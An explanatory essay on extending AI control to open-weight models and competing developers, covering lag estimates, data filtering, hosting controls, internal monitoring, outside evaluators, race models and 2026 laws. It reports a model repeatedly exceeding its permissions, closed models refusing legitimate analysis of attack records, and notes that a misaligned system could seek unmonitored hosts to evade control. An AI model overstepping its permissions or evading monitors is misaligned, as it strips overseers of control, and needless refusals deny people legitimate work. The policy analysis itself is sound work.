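The people running an open-weight model decide whether to apply control to it. Publishing a model's parameters, or weights, doesn't stop anyone from monitoring or containing it, but the developer can no longer do so on everyone else's behalf. Instead, the rest of the world mostly has time to prepare, because open models have so far trailed the best closed ones by several months.

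### What publication changes

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can see how people use it, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. It permanently loses all these options when it releases the weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often undo it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already available on Hugging Face.

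Those are mainly problems of misuse. If a model is misaligned, users who mean no harm also create a danger when they run it without precautions. A hospital could keep an open model on its own network, limit its permissions and have a second model review its work. Another user could give the same model a bank account, full internet access and no monitor.

Suppose that 10,000 organisations run a powerful open model, and that each one without control has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If none used control, a catastrophe would be almost certain. If 99 per cent used perfect control, the other 100 would still have a combined risk of about 10 per cent. Voluntary adoption can therefore remove most of the danger and still leave far too much. The real risks would not be independent, because the copies start with the same aims. If those aims are harmless, the 100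 organisations without control may do no damage until one of them retrains the model.

Tests before release can't settle whether a model is safe to publish, because people may later find ways to make it more capable. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By February 2025, developers could cheaply train a model with public weights to reason at length before answering, using only 1,000 worked examples.

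### Is there a plan for open models?

In two online essays, from early 2025 and February 2026, one writer argues that control does not extend to models whose weights are public. The first essay points out that nearly all control research assumes an operator who wants to keep control and will take at least basic precautions. When the writer asked researchers why they worried less about open models, the most common answer was that the best closed models would stay far enough ahead.

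The writer thinks this answer depends on too many things going right. A company would have to discover a dangerous ability in its closed model and tell the public, although it might prefer to keep quiet. Others would have to accept the evidence, although researchers disagree about what would count. Then every other developer would have to stop publishing models with that ability, or governments would have to make them stop, probably within a year and across the world.

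Suppose the company has a 70 per cent chance of speaking up, and others have a 70 per cent chance of believing it. All developers then have a 20 per cent chance of holding back voluntarily and, if they don't, governments have a 50 per cent chance of stopping them in time. The plan works only 29 per cent of the time, even though every step except voluntary restraint has at least an even chance of success. Weights can also leak. In 2023, someone posted the weights of a Llama model online within a week of Meta offering them to selected researchers.

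The second essay criticises *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for leaving out open models. Amodei proposes defences that include training models to behave well, screening what people ask them and denying access to dangerous users. All of these require someone to keep control of the weights. AI forecasters often reply that whoever has the strongest closed systems could neutralise any threat from open ones. The essay's writer objects that this would mean monitoring AI users almost everywhere, which no country could do alone, and that AI help with biological weapons is arriving well before any superintelligent defenders.

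The essays make a strong case that some people will run open models without control. They make a weaker case that such a model could take over while others are running stronger systems. Publishing the weights doesn't give anyone the computers to run them. A person who wants instructions for a weapon needs very little computing power, but an AI system trying to overpower governments would probably need a great deal. Having the weights also doesn't make someone a leading developer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that people can use an open model today but can't improve on it the way its developer can.

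### The case for open weights and the dispute of 2026

The second essay does not call for a ban either. It describes open models as an important public good and one of the few checks on the power of leading AI companies.

That view gained powerful backers in July 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had just introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

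The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they don't think closed models are safe by default. A closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few such models creates single points of failure for society. The signatories also argue that open weights let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, spread the benefits of AI beyond a handful of companies, and give defenders abilities comparable to those of attackers.

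Some of this applies directly to control. Outsiders can study an open model's internal workings without its developer's permission, and AISI's researchers do some safety work that requires the weights. If a company's leaders tried to seize power with obedient AI, other people would at least have capable systems of their own. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, closed models refused on security grounds to analyse records of the attack, so the company used open models on its own computers, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

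The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison is weaker for AI because nobody can yet read a model's parameters, as programmers read source code, well enough to rule out a hidden aim. Also, people usually install software repairs because the flaw endangers them, but a flaw in an AI model may mainly endanger others, so its users have less reason to replace it.

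Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do little about criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

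Both sides had money at stake. Axios pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from closed ones. But OpenAI and Google signed within days, and Anthropic did not. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei's support for exempting less capable models partly answers this charge, though a small company that built a very capable model would still have to comply.

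Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree less than their quarrel suggested, since he opposed a ban and they accepted that some protections are necessary. They differ on when those protections should start. The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for most products because the maker can recall them. Nobody can recall published weights, so the case for testing first is stronger for them. Amodei's statement still leaves a lot unresolved. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but Astral Codex Ten points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

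### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, and an earlier estimate of its was three months. On hacking tasks, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tests of particular skills, and the seven-month figure comes from long simulated network attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

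Newer figures mostly fall within the same range, with one exception. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between an open model's release and when a public closed model first reached the same score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a later estimate of the lag in hacking.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
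| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, undated | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

A model that does well on general tests may still be weak at something dangerous. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test of the ability to exploit software flaws, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

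Tests can understate or overstate the lag. One comparison suggests that public benchmarks, which developers can train for, understate it by almost a factor of two. But researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals, which would make the lag look too long.

### What can defenders do with a few months?

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Control could let developers use those systems for defence without first showing that they are aligned.

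If controlled systems need one month to find the flaws that a new model could exploit, programmers need another to repair them, and users take three more to install the repairs, the work takes five months. Defenders finish two months early if the open model arrives after seven months, and a month late if it arrives after four. With Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days, most users would still be unprotected. Faster AI wouldn't help much, because users would still need three months even if finding and repairing the flaws took no time. Defenders should plan for the shortest lag they might face, because some open models, like Kimi, arrive sooner than average.

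If defenders kept the same lead in months, faster progress would put their systems further ahead but give people no more time to install repairs or change the law. In the illustrative rating model, where AI systems gain 200 points a year, a four-month lead is worth 67 points, enough to win about 60 per cent of evenly matched contests. If the rate of progress tripled, the same four-month lead would be worth 200 points and win 76 per cent.

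The lag could also shrink suddenly. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in closed models in April 2026. A company can shorten the lag by training its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, and a thief could publish a closed model's weights. But Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything, so some defenders could have more time than the public figures imply.

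Astral Codex Ten treats an AI takeover from open models as a fairly minor concern, because it expects developers of closed systems to have about six months to warn everyone and prepare. It considers human misuse a bigger concern, but expects governments to act after the first serious incident. That prediction may be right, but a ban after the incident wouldn't remove the model from computers that already had it. If the dangerous ability were already public, governments would have to defend against it for as long as people could run the model.

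### Which remedies could work?

#### Withholding the most capable weights

If every developer of open models waited three months longer before publishing, a four-month lag would become seven, but it would stay at four if even one equally capable developer refused to wait. Some developers are already publishing less, though not always for safety. Meta has moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and companies are taking longer to release weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A company that withholds weights to make money may resume publishing when that becomes more profitable.

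Developers also need a sensible way to decide what to withhold. In 2025, before publishing an open model called gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts with each release. If each release may be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded the first, although no single step looked large. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without comparable evaluations.

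One proposal is to set shared standards that become stricter as models become more capable, and to make some weights available only to verified users. This would preserve much of the outside scrutiny that supporters of open weights want, but it would do less for people who value being able to use models without anyone's permission.

#### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment in which researchers filtered out material on biological weapons when training fairly small models. The models scored close to chance on questions about the subject, and did not catch up with an unfiltered model even after considerable further training on that material. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing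 power used for training. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with a question.

Moonshot tried something similar with a much larger model. It removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on the company's own hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The model still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the spread of hacking ability but didn't reverse it. Nobody had independently verified the results.

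Filtering a model's training data is the closest thing to control that can still work once the weights are public, because it limits what the model can do whatever its aims are. It suits narrow dangers, such as the misuse of virology, better than misalignment in general. A system trying to gain power would rely on planning, programming and persuasion, and a developer can't remove those skills without removing most of what makes the model useful.

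Another method changes the model's aims. The same explainer describes how researchers cut a model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent by adding many examples of well-behaved AI to its early training. Some of the effect survived later training. The method is alignment rather than control, and it protects better against careless users than against people who want a dangerous model and will retrain it.

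#### Controls at hosting companies

The largest open models are too big for most people to run. @IT describes Kimi K3 as impractical to run locally, so most users need a company with suitable computers to run it for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. This was twice the volume that OpenAI's service for outside developers had handled at the end of March.

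A company that hosts an open-weight model can do much of what the developer of a closed model does. It can monitor agents, restrict their access to other computers, and shut them down. If ten hosts served 90% of a model's users, persuading those ten to adopt control would achieve more than appealing to thousands of customers.

The remaining tenth would be the problem, because hosts compete partly on privacy. Customers who dislike monitoring may move to a host that doesn't do it, and a government or large company can buy its own computers. A misaligned system that could copy itself would also have reason to look for an unmonitored host. Hosting controls are therefore better at limiting how many uncontrolled copies can run than at preventing them. That limit is valuable against an AI system that needs thousands of copies to do serious damage, but it does little to stop a person who needs only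 one answer from a model to cause harm. Hosting controls will also protect less as computers improve and smaller models become able to do what only the largest can do now.

#### Strengthening society's defences

Better defences protect people even if a model's developer, host and user all refuse to cooperate. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter security standards for power grids and other critical infrastructure, and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also want the agencies that oversee these areas to exchange information with AI safety institutes, so that defenders learn early what new models can do.

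These measures seem the safest investment, because they would also help against a stolen closed model or a developer that never adopted control. But some take much longer than others. A company can repair a program in weeks, while a country may need years to prepare for a new disease. The best use of a short lag is therefore to finish the quick repairs, and the slow work has to begin before any model, open or closed, has the dangerous ability.

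## Do competing developers adopt control?

Developers that keep their models on their own computers can apply control themselves, and at least two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, did so by late 2026. Both monitor their own use of their most capable models and let outsiders examine some of that work. Much less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers. How long companies would keep these practices in a close race is also hard to know, because they can change their own rules.

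### Monitoring inside the companies

Internal use matters because a model can do harm before the public has access to it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents within days of each other, and neither involved a version that ordinary people could use, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model repeatedly exceeded its permissions. OpenAI stopped using that model internally and later resumed on a limited scale, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*

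*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, is the fullest account of the company's present practice. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it keeps the model off the live internet and relies on containment and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, it can reach more systems, and OpenAI depends more on alignment. The company monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and "most" other settings.

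OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A person or system still has to recognise the problem before giving that instruction.

Anthropic's August risk report describes a similar combination. Automated monitors review internal use after the fact, while containment, reviews of code changes and automatic blocking are meant to stop some harmful actions before they take effect. Anthropic also reviews new models before its staff can use them.

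Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, called for treating a model as an untrusted insider. In September 2025, the company said it would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. These statements of intent don't establish how much of its internal model use Google DeepMind now monitors.

Other developers' public documents are less informative about control. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are mainly dangers from people misusing a model. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered loss of control, but its main measure was a test of how often a model lies. Both documents are old for this field. The Chinese developer Moonshot filters its training data, but this is no evidence of how it supervises its own agents.

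A company that doesn't disclose monitoring may still do it. Singapore AISI found some monitoring of nearly all leading systems, and any company that runs thousands of agents has ordinary reasons to watch them, such as cost and security. But outsiders can't give a company much credit for safeguards they know nothing about. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have revealed things that embarrassed the companies. He doubts that a legal duty to publish such reports would achieve as much if a company such as xAI or Meta decided to game it.

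### Outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that this was "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

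Anthropic came closer to keeping the promise. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction.

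Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which reviews the risk of biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no money from AI companies, which makes its findings easier to trust.

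OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but gave them narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It is assessing whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
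- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Nor can any of the evaluators read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

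These restrictions matter because evaluators often don't think to request the most useful evidence about control. An evaluator who can read only one training run's records won't discover that another team has switched off its monitor.

Google and Meta also work with METR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and they and xAI signed the White House accord on independent assessments. None of this shows that any of them has given outsiders access like METR's at Anthropic.

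### What would make a developer stop?

Until February 2026 Anthropic had the clearest rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The promise applied only when safeguards were missing, but it applied regardless of what rivals did, and people often call it unconditional.

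Anthropic (2026) replaced that rule on 24 February. It would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The new policy still requires delay in some cases, mainly when Anthropic has a significant lead, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

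Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people easily took the commitments for a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the promise in making important decisions, so breaking it makes later agreements harder. Both points seem right. A pledge that a company may revise when its rivals don't follow still has some value, but it is weakest in a close race.

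In November Anthropic added two restraints of its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving towards a cliff in fog at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85.

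The wait may slow research by less than two weeks, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made them 20 per cent faster, a two-week wait sets research back by roughly two or three days. It also gives Anthropic time to test its monitors on the new model before relying on it for research, which is useful for control. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

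OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal safety group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI stopped several times in 2026, so it was more cautious that year than its written rules might suggest.

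| Developer | Monitoring of internal use | Outside checks | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All internal deployments that use tools, and most other settings | Four organisations with narrow tasks | Inadequate safeguards for a Critical model, though leaders can reject advice |
| Anthropic | Automated review after the fact, with some blocking | METR has nearly an employee's access, and others have less | Inadequate safeguards, mainly if it has a significant lead or rivals are equally careful |
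| Google DeepMind | Planned, but extent unclear | Works with METR, but extent of access unclear | Safety reviews at set capability levels |
| Meta | Little disclosed | Works with METR, but extent of access unclear | In its 2025 framework, a critical risk it could not reduce |
| xAI | Little disclosed | Signed the White House accord | No clear public rule. Elon Musk endorsed slower progress but named no policy |
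| Leading Chinese developers | Little disclosed | Little disclosed | Little disclosed |

### How a race reduces care

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) how competition could make developers less careful than any of them would like. In their model, each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum m. Each chooses a level of care s between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds powerful AI first. The probability that the world then avoids catastrophe equals the winner's s.

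A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe if e is 1.

When teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each does best by choosing

s = m / (n × e),

up to a maximum of 1. More rivals mean less care, because a team's care protects the world only if that team wins, and each of ten equal teams wins only a tenth of the time.

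When every team knows every other team's ability, the leader chooses

s = lead / e,

again up to 1. At full enmity the runner-up would abandon all care rather than lose, so the leader can afford only as much care as its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a care level of 0.3, and the chance of catastrophe is 70 per cent.

The table shows the winner's average level of care when m is 2 and enmity is complete.

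| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Everyone knows everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 58% |
| 3 | 67% | 47% |
| 5 | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 20% | 18% |

Knowledge reduces care here because teams that can see they are in a close race take more risks. Enmity matters more than knowledge when there are many teams. With five teams, halving enmity would raise average care from 40 to 80 per cent if the teams lack this knowledge, and from 33 to 55 per cent if they have it.

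This implies that outside evaluations could make rivals hurry. METR's November assessment, for example, gave Anthropic's rivals a rough idea of how fast the company was moving. But evaluators can also report how careful a company is, and the model leaves out the possibility that a team takes more care because it has seen a rival do so. Evaluators might therefore do the most good by publishing detailed findings about safeguards and vaguer ones about progress.

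The model also assumes that care always slows a team down, that there is only one race, and that the teams can't make agreements. The first assumption is weaker for control measures that slow a developer only slightly.

### An experiment with a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It paired 338 participants, recruited online, as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more per round. Races lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending before each further round, so the average race lasted nine.

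The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it. But winners risked a setback in which they would lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe.

Unsafe development was tempting even when the maximum setback risk was 90 per cent. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would get 59 units. A player who secretly planned one Unsafe round would win outright with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, for an expected 99 units. If both players reasoned this way, they would be level again and both would risk a setback.

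Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Participants were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Suppose a participant was level with the opponent, had just chosen Safe, and had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe next. The estimated chance rose to about 65 per cent if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, or to about 57 per cent if both had just chosen Safe but the participant was one step behind.

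The evidence is stronger for the response to the opponent than for the effect of falling behind. The effect of falling behind was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out participants' first choices. It also seems to have reversed for participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

AI companies face different incentives from the experiment's participants. The participants could hurt only themselves, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people, so a company has less reason to be careful than they did. On the other hand, companies have regulators, reputations and staff who object, and they can talk to one another. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more carefully people would have acted without one. It gives modest support to the idea that carelessness spreads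 between competitors, and weak support to the idea that those who are behind are the most reckless.

### Competition, accidents or the law?

Competition seems to explain why Anthropic weakened its pledge five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules. Its new policy also resembles the leader's choice in the race model, in which a developer can be careful only in proportion to its lead.

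Accidents better explain the stronger safeguards that followed. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on containment alone, and it then extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. A general wish to look responsible would not have produced such a specific change. Amodei also cited the incident as a reason for his September proposals, but his other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer.

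The law had a smaller visible effect on what the companies did. California did not sue OpenAI over some 80 incidents until the week the company announced its evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked its agreements with the evaluators to the White House accord, but Altman had made his pledge more than two weeks before the accord. Legal duties clearly affect what companies write. OpenAI published a separate governance framework showing how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one for California alongside its own policy. OpenAI's lawyers may also have seen the lawsuits coming, in which case the law had more influence than the dates suggest.

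Competition can also make companies more careful. Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's promise the same day to match Anthropic on evaluators fits this account. His company's narrower agreements two months later show the limits of this effect, since it is easier for a rival to announce a practice than to adopt it.

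The most likely explanation is therefore that accidents made the companies willing to act, while competition influenced how far they went. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. If accidents are the main reason for the improvement, some of it may fade during a long period without accidents.

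### When only a few employees care

A company can also adopt some control measures without its leaders caring much about them. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris imagines a rushed developer with only ten employees who take misalignment seriously. They have little influence, so their safeguards have to use few resources and stay out of other people's way. All they can do is make it easier for the company to let them continue than to fire them.

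Shlegeris thinks ten such people could still reduce the risk substantially, and an example with two developers supports him. Suppose a careless developer has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 5 per cent chance. If the ten employees cut the careless developer's risk to 15 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 24 to about 19 per cent. Making the careful developer perfectly safe would lower it only to 20 per cent.

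Commenters doubted that the ten-person team would have much computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines it with 3 per cent of the company's total, while one critic thought 0.3 per cent more likely. If monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing power used for inference, as at OpenAI, 3 per cent would be enough to monitor inference that used 15 per cent of the company's total. With 0.3 per cent, the team could cover only 1.5 per cent, unless it used monitors that needed less computing power or checked only a sample.

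The same critic argued that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. He made a partial exception for monitoring that reviews internal use after the fact, because it doesn't delay anyone. But if the monitoring showed that a model was misbehaving, the ten might lack the authority to shut the model down.

The company might also keep the team away from its most sensitive projects, or decide that people who worry about misalignment are too much trouble to employ. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the firings were justified, they show how easily a company can remove a small group.

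Shlegeris therefore wants people outside the company to do as much of the work as possible in advance. If the careless company is ahead, more careful rivals could focus on safeguards that the ten employees there can install, even if this makes the rivals' own systems somewhat less safe. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should focus on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave general safety research to others. In both cases, a safeguard that ten people can run without help may protect more of the world than a better one that needs the chief executive's support.

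## What could extend control to developers who decline it?

There are two ways to protect the world from a developer that declines control. One is to get the developer to change course, by requiring safeguards by law or making them easy to adopt. The other is to slow AI development, which keeps systems' abilities closer to those of their monitors and leaves more time for alignment research. An enforced slowdown would limit even a developer that adopted no safeguards, but it needs far more political will.

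*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will exists. Lead time here means the time available for safety work before a less careful rival catches up.

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
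| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | Little or none |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort. He still thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

### Laws already passed

A law can bind careless developers as well as careful ones. By December 2026, the EU and three American states had passed laws covering the most powerful models, though two of the four don't take effect until January 2027.

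| Law | Status in December 2026 | Loss of control | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and enforceable since August 2026 | One of four risks that signatories to the code must assess and keep acceptable | Largely outside the Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Regular risk summaries for the state |
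| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Quarterly risk summaries for the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's law | Similar to California's law, with independent audits |

The EU's rules are the strictest on paper. Developers who sign the code of practice promise not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show it complies with the AI Act. A bigger gap is that the Act's duties cover models a company puts on the EU market, and a company could use a model for months to speed up its own research without selling it to anyone.

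The American laws deal with internal use more directly. The bill text published by the New York State Senate defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The listed causes include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that they have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

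None of the American laws requires a developer to monitor its agents or keep them off the internet. They mainly require a company to publish its precautions and then take them, so a company that wants to take few precautions can publish only those few. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer won't start spending $200 million a year on monitoring, as in the earlier example, to avoid a $3 million fine.

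The laws could still spread control indirectly. A company that must report the risks of using its models internally has to identify those risks first, and regulators will notice if its reports are much less detailed than its rivals'. Illinois's audits may help most, because an auditor can check whether the promised safeguards exist. The public will learn less than regulators. New York lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify what they remove, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

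#### What Congress might do

Congress could override the state laws or extend them to the whole country, but it had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws by other means, including an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them. None of these attempts was a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

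The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both houses in November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These requirements would add outside checks on the kind of internal use where control may matter most.

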